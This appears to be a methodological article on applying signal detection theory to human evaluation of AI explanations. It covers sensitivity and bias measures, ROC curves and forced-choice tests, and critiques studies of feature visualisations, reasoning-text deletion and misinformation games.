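Catch trials are items that anyone who is paying attention and has understood the instructions should get right. They help researchers tell whether poor results come from a useless explanation or from a careless or confused participant. Hase and Bansal used a screening test for a similar purpose and excluded two people with low scores. Kim and colleagues checked that participants could follow a simple decision tree. Participants did so 86.5% of the time, so confusion about decision trees probably didn't cause their poor results with a tree-based explanation. Researchers should decide before the study how many failures will exclude someone. They shouldn't base exclusions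 on the scored items, because that may remove the people whom the explanation failed to help.

### When people need outside knowledge

Blocking outside knowledge makes sense when testing what people have learned about a model, but it can defeat the purpose of a test of error detection. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) proved that an explanation derived only from the model can help someone who knows nothing about the task predict the model's output, but can't help them judge whether that output is correct once they have seen it.

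They illustrate this with an alien who knows no human language and has to sort articles by topic. If an explanation highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model associates this string of letters with sport, but not whether the association is sensible. The proof assumes that the model has already made the best prediction it can, so the explanation contains no further evidence about the correct answer.

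Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 242 people used someone's age and education to guess whether that person earned more than $50,000. Everyone saw an AI's prediction and which of the two attributes it had supposedly relied on. Some participants saw the attributes only as "feature A" and "feature B", so they couldn't use what they knew about incomes. They agreed with the AI 71% of the time, compared with 54% for participants who saw the attributes' real names.

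Explanations also had a smaller effect of their own. Among people who believed that education matters more than age, agreement was 91% when the explanation highlighted education and 84% when it highlighted age, although the predictions were the same. The experiment shows that people use their knowledge to judge an explanation, but it doesn't show whether they judge it well, because it measured agreement rather than accuracy.

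In later work, Baer and colleagues removed outside knowledge and found that only some participants predicted the AI well above chance, even with fully correct explanations. Palod and colleagues kept enough outside knowledge for people to follow the arguments. One of their groups saw a case for and against each answer, both written by a different model, DeepSeek V3. Any benefit could have come from DeepSeek V3's knowledge of science, which effectively gave participants a second opinion. Chen and colleagues' proof doesn't rule out that kind of help.

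### Which shortcuts signal detection corrects

Signal detection analysis deals well with people who assume that the model is right, because it treats this habit as response bias. Someone who accepts every output may have high accuracy, but they flag wrong and correct outputs at the same rate, so they show no sensitivity.

This can change how a result looks. Palod and colleagues' participants were right 60.4% of the time both with the model's reasoning text and with the two-sided explanations. The accuracy and acceptance rates that Palod and colleagues report imply the following:

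| What people saw | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 47% | 39% | 0.2 |
| Reasoning text | 45% | 24% | 0.6 |
| Arguments for and against | 53% | 32% | 0.5 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanations helped people tell correct answers from wrong ones. Judging by these figures, though, the reasoning text seems to have helped about as much and to have made people more reluctant to flag anything. With 25 people in each group and eight answers per person, none of the differences is estimated precisely.

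The analysis can't correct for leakage or prior knowledge, because both help people tell the cases apart. In the example of the 100 film reviews, suppose the signal is a review that the model calls positive. The participant who always gives the correct label says "positive" for 74% of the reviews that the model calls positive and for 11% of the others. That gives a sensitivity of about 1.9, although this person knows nothing about the model. On the 16 balanced reviews, both rates are 50%, so the sensitivity is zero.

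## Yes-or-no judgments: separating sensitivity from response bias

A reviewer who flags some of a model's outputs as wrong produces a hit rate, H, and a false-alarm rate, F. Two formulas turn these rates into sensitivity and criterion:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% gives 0, 84% gives about 1 and 16% gives about −1. Most spreadsheets can calculate it, for example with NORM.S.INV in Excel.

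The formulas follow from the two overlapping curves. The curve for correct outputs is centred at 0 and the curve for wrong outputs at d′, and the reviewer flags any output with evidence above a cut-off k. F is the share of correct outputs above the cut-off, so z(F) = −k. H is the share of wrong outputs above it, so z(H) = d′ − k. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) gives d′. The criterion c is the distance from the midpoint between the curves to the cut-off, k − d′/2, which equals −[z(H) + z(F)]/2.

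Here is how the formulas apply to three groups of reviewers, when half of the outputs are wrong:

| What reviewers see | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.10 | 0.29 | 70% |
| Explanation A | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.10 | −0.29 | 70% |
| Explanation B | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 0 | 80% |

Reviewers catch a third more errors with either explanation. With explanation A, they also flag twice as many correct outputs, and their sensitivity does not change. Only explanation B makes them better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones.

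The criterion, c, changes with explanation B as well, from 0.29 to 0, even though reviewers are no more likely to flag a correct output. Their cut-off hasn't moved relative to the curve for correct outputs, but the curve for wrong outputs is now farther from that curve. This shifts the midpoint between the two curves, and c is measured from that midpoint. A change in c is therefore a weak sign that people have decided to demand more or less evidence before flagging an output.

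If each person has judged enough cases, researchers should calculate d′ for each person and then average the results. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes two people trying to recognise faces they saw earlier. One says "old" to 84% of the old faces and 16% of the new ones, and the other says it to 98% and 50%. Both have a d′ of about 2. Averaging their rates gives 91% and 33%, which yields a d′ of 1.8, because the average mixes two different criteria. The d′ values calculated earlier from Palod and colleagues' group rates may be slightly low for this reason.

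### Perfect scores

The formulas break down when a reviewer flags every wrong output or no correct ones, because z is infinite at 100% and at 0%. This happens often when people judge only a few cases. The log-linear correction avoids it by adding half a case to each count and one case to each total:

H = (hits + 0.5) / (number of wrong outputs + 1)

F = (false alarms + 0.5) / (number of correct outputs + 1)

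*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) applies this correction to tests in which job candidates check an AI's work. A hit is an error that the candidate corrects, and a false alarm is a true statement that the candidate changes. The paper recommends putting true but surprising statements beside the errors to identify candidates who suspect everything.

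The corrected score depends on the number of cases in the test. A reviewer who flags all 10 wrong outputs and 2 of 10 correct ones gets a d′ of 2.4. A reviewer who flags all 100 wrong outputs and 20 of 100 correct ones gets 3.4, although the uncorrected rates are identical. A comparison between groups is fair only if everyone judges the same number of cases of each kind and the researchers correct everyone's rates, even those that aren't perfect.

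If many participants have perfect rates, the test probably needs changing. It may be too easy or too short, or it may push people strongly towards one answer. The encyclopedia advises researchers to fix the test rather than replace d′ with hits minus false alarms, even though that difference can always be calculated.

### ROC curves

A single pair of rates shows how a reviewer performs at one cut-off. To see the same person at several cut-offs, researchers can ask for a confidence rating instead of a yes or no. Suppose reviewers without explanations rate 100 wrong outputs and 100 correct ones:

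| Rating | Wrong outputs | Correct outputs | Hit rate, counting this rating and those above as flags | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surely wrong | 35 | 7 | 35% | 7% |
| Probably wrong | 25 | 13 | 60% | 20% |
| Probably correct | 20 | 20 | 80% | 40% |
| Surely correct | 20 | 60 | 100% | 100% |

Plotting the hit rates against the false-alarm rates gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Someone who can't tell the cases apart produces a diagonal line. Greater sensitivity bends the curve towards the top left corner, where a person flags every wrong output and no correct ones. Changing the criterion moves a person along their curve without changing its shape.

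In this example, reviewers with explanation A had a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 40%. They could have reached the same rates without the explanation by flagging everything they weren't sure was correct. Explanation B's rates, 80% and 20%, lie above the curve, so reviewers could not have reached them just by changing their cut-off.

The area under the curve summarises sensitivity in one number. It runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination, and equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong output looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. For a d′ of 1.10, the area is 0.78. Joining the few points above with straight lines gives 0.75, because the lines run below the curve.

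Accuracy misleads because it can change when only the criterion does. When half of the cases are signals, accuracy depends only on the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, so points with equal accuracy lie on a straight line parallel to the diagonal. The curve of equal sensitivity meets such a line at two points at most. Accuracy was the same without an explanation and with explanation A because their criteria, 0.29 and −0.29, are equally far from zero. If reviewers became even more willing to flag outputs, and flagged 94% of wrong ones and 67% of correct ones, their sensitivity would still be 1.10, but their accuracy would fall from 70% to 63%. A researcher counting right answers would conclude that the explanation had made people worse at the task, and a larger study would make that conclusion look more certain.

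The face-recognition example shows the same problem, since the two people had accuracies of 84% and 74% despite equal sensitivity. According to the encyclopedia, every measure of accuracy, including percent correct, implies some theory of how people decide. Hits minus false alarms would be the right measure if people either knew the answer or guessed, with nothing in between. That could sometimes be true of people who see explanations. Someone who has worked out that a model calls any picture with snow a wolf may know its output for certain, and someone who hasn't may be guessing. Researchers can check this with confidence ratings, because all-or-nothing knowledge would produce a straight ROC line.

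### When one kind of case varies more

The formula for d′ also assumes that the two evidence curves are equally wide. Wrong outputs may well vary more than correct ones, because some errors are glaring and others barely visible. When the widths differ, d′ changes with the criterion even if the curves don't move.

Suppose a reviewer's evidence that an output is wrong has a standard deviation 1.25 times as large for wrong outputs as for correct ones. The reviewer flags 72.6% of wrong outputs and 30.9% of correct ones, which gives a d′ of 1.10. The reviewer then requires stronger evidence before flagging an output, and flags 42.1% of wrong outputs and 6.7% of correct ones. d′ rises to 1.30, although only the cut-off has changed.

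Ratings reveal the problem. If both curves are bell-shaped, plotting z(H) against z(F) for each cut-off gives a straight line, and its slope, s, is the width of the non-signal curve divided by the width of the signal curve. Equal widths give a slope of 1. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, gives a typical slope of about 0.80 for human recognition memory, the same as in the example. A measure called d_a allows for the difference:

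d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

This gives 1.10 for the reviewer both before and after the change. The area under the curve is another option that requires fewer assumptions about shape. Both measures need ratings or another way to get several cut-offs, because you can't tell from one hit rate and one false-alarm rate whether the widths are equal. Asking for confidence on every trial takes little extra effort, and researchers who expect the criterion to move in an explanation study should probably do it.

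### Conclusions that changed

*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) points out that straight ROC lines are rare in psychology. Measures that assume them have misled researchers in several fields, including eyewitness memory. Police can show a witness all the photographs in a lineup at once or one at a time. Researchers used to compare the two methods by dividing the rate at which witnesses picked the culprit by the rate at which they picked someone when the culprit was absent. Showing the photographs one at a time gave the higher ratio, 7.7 versus 5.8 in a 2011 meta-analysis, and about a third of American police precincts adopted that method.

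A stricter criterion can by itself raise the ratio of hits to false alarms. In the table of ratings, counting "probably wrong" as well as "surely wrong" as a flag gives 60% hits and 20% false alarms, a ratio of 3. Counting only "surely wrong" gives 35% and 7%, a ratio of 5, from the same reviewers. Witnesses who saw photographs one at a time also used a stricter criterion, because they were less willing to pick anyone. Mickes and colleagues compared the ROC curves in 2012 and found that witnesses discriminated better when they saw all the photographs together.

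Subtracting false alarms from hits led to a similar mistake in research on reasoning. In a typical experiment, people judge whether a conclusion follows from two premises. When it doesn't follow, they accept it about 70% of the time if it is believable and about 10% if it isn't. Researchers subtracted these rates from the acceptance rates for valid arguments and found a larger difference for unbelievable conclusions. They took this to mean that people reason better about conclusions they don't believe, and tried for about thirty years to explain why.

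The larger difference can arise without better reasoning. If sensitivity were 1.10 throughout, people would accept 95% of valid believable conclusions and 43% of valid unbelievable ones. Acceptance rates for valid and invalid conclusions would then differ by 25 points when the conclusions were believable and 33 when they were unbelievable, purely because people are readier to accept what they already believe. Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, describe how a similar signal detection analysis called every existing theory of the effect into question.

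### The dispute over misinformation games

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed experiments on two online games meant to help people recognise false news. In *Bad News*, which takes about 15 minutes, the player builds a following by spreading misinformation. *Go Viral!* is a shorter version about COVID-19. In most of the original experiments, people rated news items on a seven-point scale before and after playing, and researchers compared the average ratings. People trusted false items less after playing, so the researchers concluded that the games improved their ability to spot misinformation. Some reports left the ratings of true items out of the main analysis or didn't give them at all.

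In the reanalysis, the signal is a true news item, so a positive criterion means that someone is reluctant to believe the news. A rise in general scepticism can look like better judgment. Suppose someone believes 94% of true stories and 67% of false ones, then becomes more sceptical and believes 80% and 40%. Belief in false stories has fallen by 27 points and belief in true ones by only 14, but sensitivity is 1.10 both times.

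Modirrousta-Galian and Higham used the seven-point ratings from five studies to draw ROC curves. In one study, the area under the curve rose from 0.73 to 0.75 among 96 people who played *Bad News*, and from 0.70 to 0.71 among 102 people in a comparison group. The players also became clearly more sceptical, but the comparison group's scepticism hardly changed.

When they combined the studies, players' discrimination had improved by 0.08 standard deviations compared with people who played *Tetris* or nothing, which was not statistically significant. Players had also become more sceptical by 0.41 standard deviations, which was significant. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham concluded that the games mostly make people doubt all news. However, the reported test statistics imply that the 0.08 has a margin of error of about 0.3 either way, so the games could have produced a modest gain in discrimination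 that five studies were too few to detect.

The largest study had shown a gain from 0.88 to 0.91 among 13,564 players, but it had no comparison group. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham attribute the gain to the study's items. The three false stories were ambiguous, while the two true ones were so obviously reliable that players had little room to become more doubtful about them. A study of explanations could produce a misleading gain in the same way if the wrong outputs were hard to judge and the correct ones were obviously fine.

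Later evidence on the games is mixed. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that games and videos of this kind improved discrimination without making people more sceptical in general. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford points out that all 33 experiments came from the extended research group that developed the approach, so a shared flaw, such as unrealistically obvious false items, could affect them all. He also describes an independent study in which people became more sceptical without discriminating better. Four other teams found the same when they repeated one of the *Bad News* experiments with more true items. Average ratings of false items alone could not have shown whether people had become better at discriminating or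 only more sceptical.

Even a well-measured change in bias can have more than one cause. Players may have started to demand more evidence before believing a story, which is a change of cut-off. Or they may have noticed signs of manipulation in every story, including true ones, which made them all look less credible. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham show that both accounts predict the same hit and false-alarm rates. Likewise, an explanation that makes every output look more doubtful would lower c just as much as an instruction to flag more outputs.

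People may also learn during a test that one answer is usually right. Most of the *Bad News* studies used more false items than true ones, which could have taught people to answer "false" more often. A comparison group that judges the same items shows how much of the change comes from this learning, if both groups learn equally from the items.

### Recommendations in a word puzzle

Benk and Miller compared several kinds of AI help on a task in which participants looked for themes in sets of words. They recruited 320 people in the UK and analysed the answers of 290. Each person did ten training rounds with feedback and ten test rounds without it. Benk and Miller prepared the AI's output in advance with GPT-4 so that it was right 70% of the time.

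Participants were randomly assigned to five groups. The baseline criterion was 1.16, meaning people working alone were very reluctant to say a theme was there. The table gives the changes from that baseline, each with a standard error of 0.06.

| What the group had | Change in criterion |
|---|---|
| No AI | Baseline |
| A recommendation | −0.19 |
| A recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 |
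| A recommendation with tools for exploring other interpretations | −0.21 |
| Evidence to explore, but no recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

The change was significant in all three groups with recommendations, but accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly across the five groups. Sensitivity improved in every group between training and test, most of all in the group that explored evidence without a recommendation. That group was also the slowest, at 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their criterion was no different.

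The explanation probably lowered the criterion further than the recommendation alone did. If the groups were about the same size, the 0.15 gap between them is about two and a half standard errors. But the explanation came with signs of uncertainty, so the experiment can't show which of the two mattered.

The result for people who explored evidence without a recommendation is less clear than Benk and Miller suggest. They say this design kept people's standards similar to those of people working alone, but the margin of error runs from about −0.21 to 0.03, which includes the −0.19 found for people who got only a recommendation. This group differed clearly from people who got a recommendation with an explanation, but not from those who got only a recommendation.

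The criterion moved from very cautious towards neutral, though Benk and Miller call the lower value a "hidden bias". For someone with a sensitivity of 1, lowering the criterion from 1.16 to 0.82 would raise the share of themes found from 25% to 37% and the false alarm rate from 5% to 9%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how serious each kind of mistake is and how often a theme is present.

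The shift also doesn't prove that people lowered their standard of evidence. Participants working alone seldom said yes. If the AI recommended yes more often than that, anyone who sometimes copied its answer would say yes more often, which would lower their criterion. Benk and Miller could distinguish these possibilities by calculating the criterion separately for sets where the AI recommended yes and sets where it recommended no.

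Because the signal was a theme, sensitivity measures how well people solved puzzles with help, not how well they understood GPT-4. Researchers could rescore the same answers by treating a wrong recommendation as the signal and a rejection as a "yes" response. But with an AI that is right 70% of the time, each person would see only about six wrong recommendations in 20 rounds, and people could still reject those by solving the puzzle themselves. To test whether people understand the model, researchers would need to ask a different question, such as what GPT-4 would answer for a new set of words.

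### Whether one number can represent understanding

Signal detection theory places every case on a single scale of evidence, but understanding a model seems to involve many things. Someone may know which part of a picture a model uses without knowing what it responds to there, or may predict its usual outputs well but its mistakes badly. The objection that d′ can't capture all this is therefore fair.

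The single scale describes the decision rather than everything the person knows. A reviewer may consider a dozen features of an output but has to combine them to answer yes or no. Sensitivity measures how well that combined judgment separates the cases in the test. It does not measure general understanding, and two people with the same d′ may know quite different things.

Researchers can learn more by calculating sensitivity separately for each type of error. Suppose the reviewers without an explanation, who caught 60% of errors overall, caught 90% of arithmetic mistakes but only 30% of cases where the model ignored relevant evidence. With false alarms at 20%, their sensitivity is 2.12 for arithmetic mistakes and 0.32 for ignored evidence, compared with 1.10 overall. An explanation might raise the hit rate for ignored evidence to 50% and lower the rate for arithmetic mistakes to 70%. Overall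 sensitivity would stay the same, even though reviewers had become better at noticing ignored evidence and worse at catching arithmetic mistakes.

Combining separate abilities into one score also requires deciding how much each matters. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* illustrates this with explanations of film recommendations. An explanation might say correctly that a film has a certain feature but wrongly that the user likes that feature. The proposed measure scores the first statement as a hit and the second as a false alarm. It offers two rules for scoring the whole explanation: a strict rule counts it as a false alarm, and a lenient one counts it as a hit. The strict rule may suit an expensive purchase, but neither rule follows from signal detection theory.

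A test of understanding can ask several yes-or-no questions, such as whether the model will change its answer and whether its current answer is wrong, and report a sensitivity for each. Yes-or-no questions can't measure some kinds of understanding, such as the ability to state a model's rule in one's own words.

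## Forced-choice trials

Researchers can avoid most of the trouble with the criterion by showing two outputs, exactly one of them wrong, and requiring the reviewer to pick the wrong one. The reviewer never answers yes or no, so a general readiness to say "yes" can't affect the score. A reviewer who distrusts the model will find both outputs more suspicious, but this doesn't change which one looks worse.

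With two options, sensitivity depends only on the proportion of right answers, PC:

d′ = √2 × z(PC)

This follows from the same two bell curves as before, each with a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer is right when the wrong output produces more evidence than the correct one. The difference between the two amounts averages d′, and its standard deviation is √2 because both amounts vary. PC is therefore Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z and turns standard deviations back into a share.

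A d′ of 1 gives about 76% correct on forced-choice trials (*Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds*). The reviewers without an explanation in the earlier example had a d′ of 1.10 and judged 70% of single outputs correctly. With pairs, they would be right 78% of the time, which is also the area under their ROC curve. Their accuracy would be higher even though they know no more than before, so researchers should compare d′ rather than raw percentages across the two kinds of test.

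### Preference for a position

People may still favour the option on the left or the one they see first. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* calls this "position bias". *Contradictory Behavioral Biases Result from the Influence of Past Stimuli on Perception* cites a series of studies that found biases in two-option tests.

To detect it, researchers can score the two orders separately. Suppose a reviewer finds the wrong output 90% of the time when it is on the left but 60% of the time when it is on the right. The overall score is 75%, which gives a d′ of 0.95. To correct for the bias, treat "left" as a "yes". H is the share of "left" answers when the wrong output is on the left, 90%, and F is the share of "left" answers when it is on the right, 40%. Then

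d′ = [z(H) − z(F)] / √2

gives 1.09. The usual formula for c gives −0.51, which is negative because the reviewer readily answers "left".

The uncorrected d′ was too low because the wrong output was on each side equally often. If it had been on the left in 70% of the trials, the same reviewer would have scored 81%, and the uncorrected d′ would have been 1.24, which is too high. Researchers should balance the positions even if they plan to correct for bias.

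*The Effect of Instrumental Timbre on Interval Discrimination*, a study of musical pitch, scores the two orders this way but doesn't divide by √2. Omitting the division doesn't affect comparisons between groups within one experiment, but it makes the values about 1.4 times too large to compare with d′ from yes-or-no judgments.

A bias that changes from trial to trial can also average out to almost nothing. In one set of results from *The Role of Response Bias in Perceptual Learning*, people seemed to have almost no preference between two intervals, with a c of 0.03. But after correctly choosing the first interval, they were right 59% of the time when the next correct answer was also the first interval and 44% when it was the second. After wrongly choosing the first interval, they were right 45% and 56% of the time, respectively. They tended to repeat a correct answer and switch after a wrong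 one. Withholding feedback during scored trials would probably reduce this habit.

### Preference for a salient option

Balancing the positions does not correct for a preference for the longer answer or the brighter picture. The study of musical pitch checked for this kind of preference. In some trials the two intervals were the same size, so neither answer was right, and the researchers counted how often people chose the one played with an instrumental sound over the one played with pure tones. A study of explanations could likewise show two correct outputs, one much longer than the other, and count how often people call the longer one wrong.

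Researchers can also score trials where the salient option is right separately from trials where it is wrong, using the same formula as for position. If the salient option is right in half of the trials, a participant who always chooses it will score 50%.

### More than two options

With m options, a person is right when the evidence for the right option exceeds the evidence for each of the others:

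PC = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)^(m−1) dx

Here x is the evidence for the right option, and φ(x − d′) is the height of its bell curve at x. Φ(x) is the chance that a given wrong option falls below x, and raising it to the power m − 1 gives the chance that all the wrong options do. The integral adds up the product of φ(x − d′) and this chance over every possible x. It has no simple solution for most values of m, but a computer can find the d′ that matches a score.

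| Sensitivity (d′) | Two options | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 48% | 39% |
| 1 | 76% | 63% | 55% |
| 2 | 92% | 87% | 82% |

The integral assumes that people have no preference among the options. Ignoring such preferences can distort d′, so *Auditory Sketches*, a study in which people sorted sounds into four categories, uses a more complicated model with a separate bias for each answer. The integral also assumes that all questions are equally hard, which is rarely true of questions about explanations. Bradley and Massof (2019), in *Estimating measures of latent variables from m-alternative forced choice responses*, extend signal detection theory to items whose difficulty has no physical measure such as brightness or size.

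People can also reach the right answer by elimination. Suppose each trial pairs a maths answer with a history answer, and the reviewer has to pick the one that is wrong. A reviewer who can check only the maths will get every trial right by choosing the history answer whenever the maths is correct. In *A mathematical model for distinguishing bias from sensitivity effects* (2013), Sridharan, Steinmetz and colleagues describe the same problem with flashes at two places on a screen. They add trials with no flash and let people answer that there was none. The test is then no longer a pure forced choice, so the criterion matters again, and their model estimates it along with sensitivity.

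### Odd-one-out and matching tasks

In an odd-one-out task, a person sees three items and picks the one that differs from the other two. Researchers use this format to test, for instance, whether the texts that activate a feature inside a language model have something in common. Unlike in an ordinary forced choice with three options, the person doesn't know what kind of difference to look for. They can't simply choose the item with the most evidence, because the odd item might have the least.

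When people choose among three items, those with a d′ of 1 answer correctly 63% of the time if they know what they are looking for, but 42% of the time if they pick the item farthest from the other two. A researcher who put 42% into the integral for three options, which assumes people know what they are looking for, would get a d′ of about 0.3 instead of 1.

In a matching task, people see a reference and choose which of two options is the same kind of thing. Their impression of the reference also varies, which makes the comparison less reliable. If it varies as much as their impression of each option, and they choose the option that seems closer to the reference, a d′ of 1 gives 58% correct instead of 76%. Researchers therefore have to decide how people probably did the task before converting a score to d′.

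### Choosing the picture that activates a unit

That decision matters for the best-known forced-choice test of explanations. In their 2020 study of example images, Borowski and colleagues tested ten people who were familiar with image-recognition networks. Each trial showed two new photographs, one that activated a unit very strongly and one that did so very weakly. The strongly activating photograph was the signal. Beside the pair were nine reference images that activated the unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly. The references were either photographs or artificial images optimised by computer for that unit.

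People chose correctly 82% of the time with artificial references and 92% with photographs, which the researchers had included only as a simple baseline. Without any references, they were close to chance. Correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with artificial references.

The two-option formula gives a d′ of 1.29 for the artificial images and 1.99 for the photographs. This assumes that people work out from the references what the unit responds to, judge how strongly each new photograph shows it, and choose the stronger one. If they instead compared each new photograph with one reference, as in the matching model above, the same scores would imply d′ values of about 2.5 and 3.5. The photographs have the higher d′ under either assumption, but the first seems more reasonable because people could look at 18 references throughout the trial.

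The difference was even larger in a second experiment, in which 23 people, ten of them experts, saw the same display. They chose correctly 72% of the time with artificial images and 91% of the time with photographs (d′ of 0.82 and 1.90). With only one reference image, accuracy fell to 64% and 73%. Experts did not do significantly better than lay people.

Borowski and colleagues designed the task to get the best possible performance, so these are high estimates. They took the new photographs from the extremes of a set of 50,000 and gave feedback after every trial. Less extreme photographs would be harder to tell apart. Some participants said they could find the answer by ruling out the weakly activating photograph, so the test can't distinguish someone who knows what a unit responds to from someone who only knows what it doesn't respond to.

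Photographs may also have had an advantage because the new images were photographs too. The researchers reply that this is the right comparison because people want to predict how a network behaves on natural images. That is a good answer if the goal is prediction, but a person could match a picture of a dog to other pictures of dogs without knowing whether the unit responds to the eyes, the fur or the whole animal.

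### Covering part of the picture

Zimmermann and colleagues made that shortcut much less useful by asking which of two partly covered copies of the same photograph activated the unit more. A computer tried every position for a square patch with sides 40% as long as the picture's. One copy had the patch where it reduced the unit's activation most, and the other where activation stayed highest.

The researchers collected over 12,000 trials from 323 people online, plus some from two of the researchers. The main results use 7,350 trials, in which 50 online participants saw each of five displays. The researchers randomised which side the right answer appeared on and excluded anyone who always chose the same side.

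| Reference images | Right answers | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.36 |
| Artificial images, photographs, or a mixture | 66–68% | 0.58–0.66 |

People scored about as well with photographs blurred outside the most important patch as with the other references. The references therefore helped somewhat, but artificial images weren't clearly better than photographs. The two researchers scored only one to six points higher than the online participants, so carelessness or confusion probably doesn't explain the low scores.

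People scored 60% without references, which shows how much a preference for a salient option can raise scores. They knew nothing about the unit, but could guess that it responded to the main object in the picture. Always choosing the copy with less of that object covered would have scored about 63%. The useful measure is therefore the gain over 60%, not over 50%. It would have been more informative still to score separately the pairs where this rule gives the wrong answer, because someone who understands the unit should beat 50% on those pairs too.

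The size of the gain may depend on how the artificial images are made. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) tested a newer method, MACO. Any picture can be described as a sum of wave patterns. MACO fixes the strength of each pattern at its average in natural photographs and adjusts only how the patterns line up, which keeps out much of the fine noise seen in older artificial images.

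In a pilot with 42 people, participants who saw no artificial images were right 83% of the time. The patch in the correct option often covered only background, which made the answer obvious. The researchers therefore moved that patch onto another object or a different part of the same object. For the main experiment they recruited 191 people, who each judged 57 pairs for three networks.

MACO images roughly doubled the odds of a right answer compared with no images. When the images were shown without the mask that fades out unimportant areas, the odds were about 2.5 times those with no images. For someone who would be right 60% of the time without images, these gains mean being right about 75% and 79% of the time, or a d′ of 0.95 and 1.14, up from 0.36. Both versions also did significantly better than the older method Borowski and Zimmermann had tested.

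Fel and colleagues' conclusion that the older method doesn't help people understand deeper models is too strong. Their reported differences imply that the older images raised the odds of a correct answer by about 30%, which would take someone from 60% to 66% correct. This gain is close to the one Zimmermann and colleagues found, although it was not statistically significant in Fel and colleagues' study.

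Two other features of the experiment make MACO's benefit harder to interpret. The units represented whole classes, such as "peacock" or "broccoli", so a participant only had to recognise the class and choose the copy in which it was more visible. A group that saw just the word "peacock" might have done equally well. The researchers also excluded 17 people for doing significantly worse than chance on the scored trials. If all 191 participants had been guessing, only about six would be expected to do that badly, so some were probably choosing the wrong copy systematically, perhaps because they misunderstood the question or the images misled them. Excluding anyone the images misled would make the images look more helpful than they were.

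### Choosing the reasoning step that mattered

Levy and colleagues asked 80 people with degrees to pick, from four sentences of reasoning text, the one whose deletion would change a later sentence. The 50 questions came from solutions to school maths problems by two language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3. Participants also saw how the later sentence would begin after the deletion, which should have made the task easier. The researchers balanced the position of the right answer and paid bonuses for high scores.

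The average score of 29% gives a d′ of about 0.15, compared with zero for guessing. Nobody scored above 48%. People spent an average of 52 seconds on each question, and those who took longer on a question were no more likely to get it right.

The average doesn't show how much the results differed between the models. People were right 38% of the time on DeepSeek-R1's text (d′ = 0.45) but 21% of the time on Qwen-3's (d′ = −0.17). People who were guessing would not score so consistently below chance, so something about the wrong options in the Qwen-3 questions must have attracted them.

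The sample questions suggest that people prefer earlier sentences that share content with the later one, which is another case of a salient option. In one question, Qwen-3 writes "Wait, 100% increase is doubling", and most people chose an earlier sentence that also said a 100% increase would double the value. The right answer was a sentence about a 150% increase. If so, people scored low because they had a definite idea of which sentence mattered and it often differed from the deletion test's answer, not because the sentences all looked alike to them.

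On half of the questions (25), at least 50% of participants chose the same sentence, but that sentence was right on only ten of them (40%). About six would be right by chance, so it isn't clear that even the majority did better than guessing.

### Whether deletion gives fair right answers

These results mean little if the deletion test picks out the wrong sentences. Levy and colleagues ran the test carefully, making each model always choose its most likely next word and using the same hardware throughout so that only the deletion could change the result. Another language model rated the similarity of the old and new sentences out of ten. The researchers counted a sentence as changed if the rating was two or lower and as unchanged if it was eight or higher, and excluded the rest. They checked 200 sentences by hand and agreed with all the ratings.

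But a model can use a sentence that it doesn't need. In the example about James's sprints, deleting the sentence that restates the 60 metres made no difference, perhaps because the model could still read the distance in the original problem. In another question, most people chose a sentence saying that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle. The model repeats this fact just before the sentence in question, so deleting one copy changes little. The people who chose it may well have been right that the model used the fact.

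Deletion can also change the next sentence for trivial reasons. Always choosing the most likely word makes the results repeatable, but when two continuations are almost equally likely, any small edit can switch the model from one to the other. In a problem about buying glasses, the later sentence is "Wait, is that right?" and the right answer is the opening remark, "Okay, let's see", 17 sentences earlier. It is hard to see how understanding the solution would lead a reader to that answer.

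Sometimes the model replaces what was deleted. When the researchers deleted "First, let me break down the problem into parts" from a solution about downloading a file, the model's next sentence began "Let me break it down step by step". This change doesn't show that the original next sentence depended on the deleted one.

Deleting a sentence is a fair way to determine the correct answers to the question participants saw, because the instructions asked about the effect of removing a sentence. It gives much weaker support for the broader claim that people misunderstand how models use their reasoning. A better test would generate many continuations with and without each sentence, and count the sentence as influential only if removing it changed the continuations more than chance variation would. Researchers could also delete every copy of a fact at once and check whether the model's final answer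 changes.

### When outputs arrive one at a time

A forced choice is realistic when people have to choose between options, such as two drafts written by a model. But most reviewers see a single output and have to decide whether to accept it. Nobody tells them that exactly one of two outputs is wrong, and they may review many correct outputs before they find an error.

A pair also lets people compare. A viewer shown two copies of the same photograph can ignore everything the copies share and look only at the covered parts. A reviewer checking a single wrong answer has no correct version to compare it with, so their sensitivity may be lower than a forced-choice test suggests.

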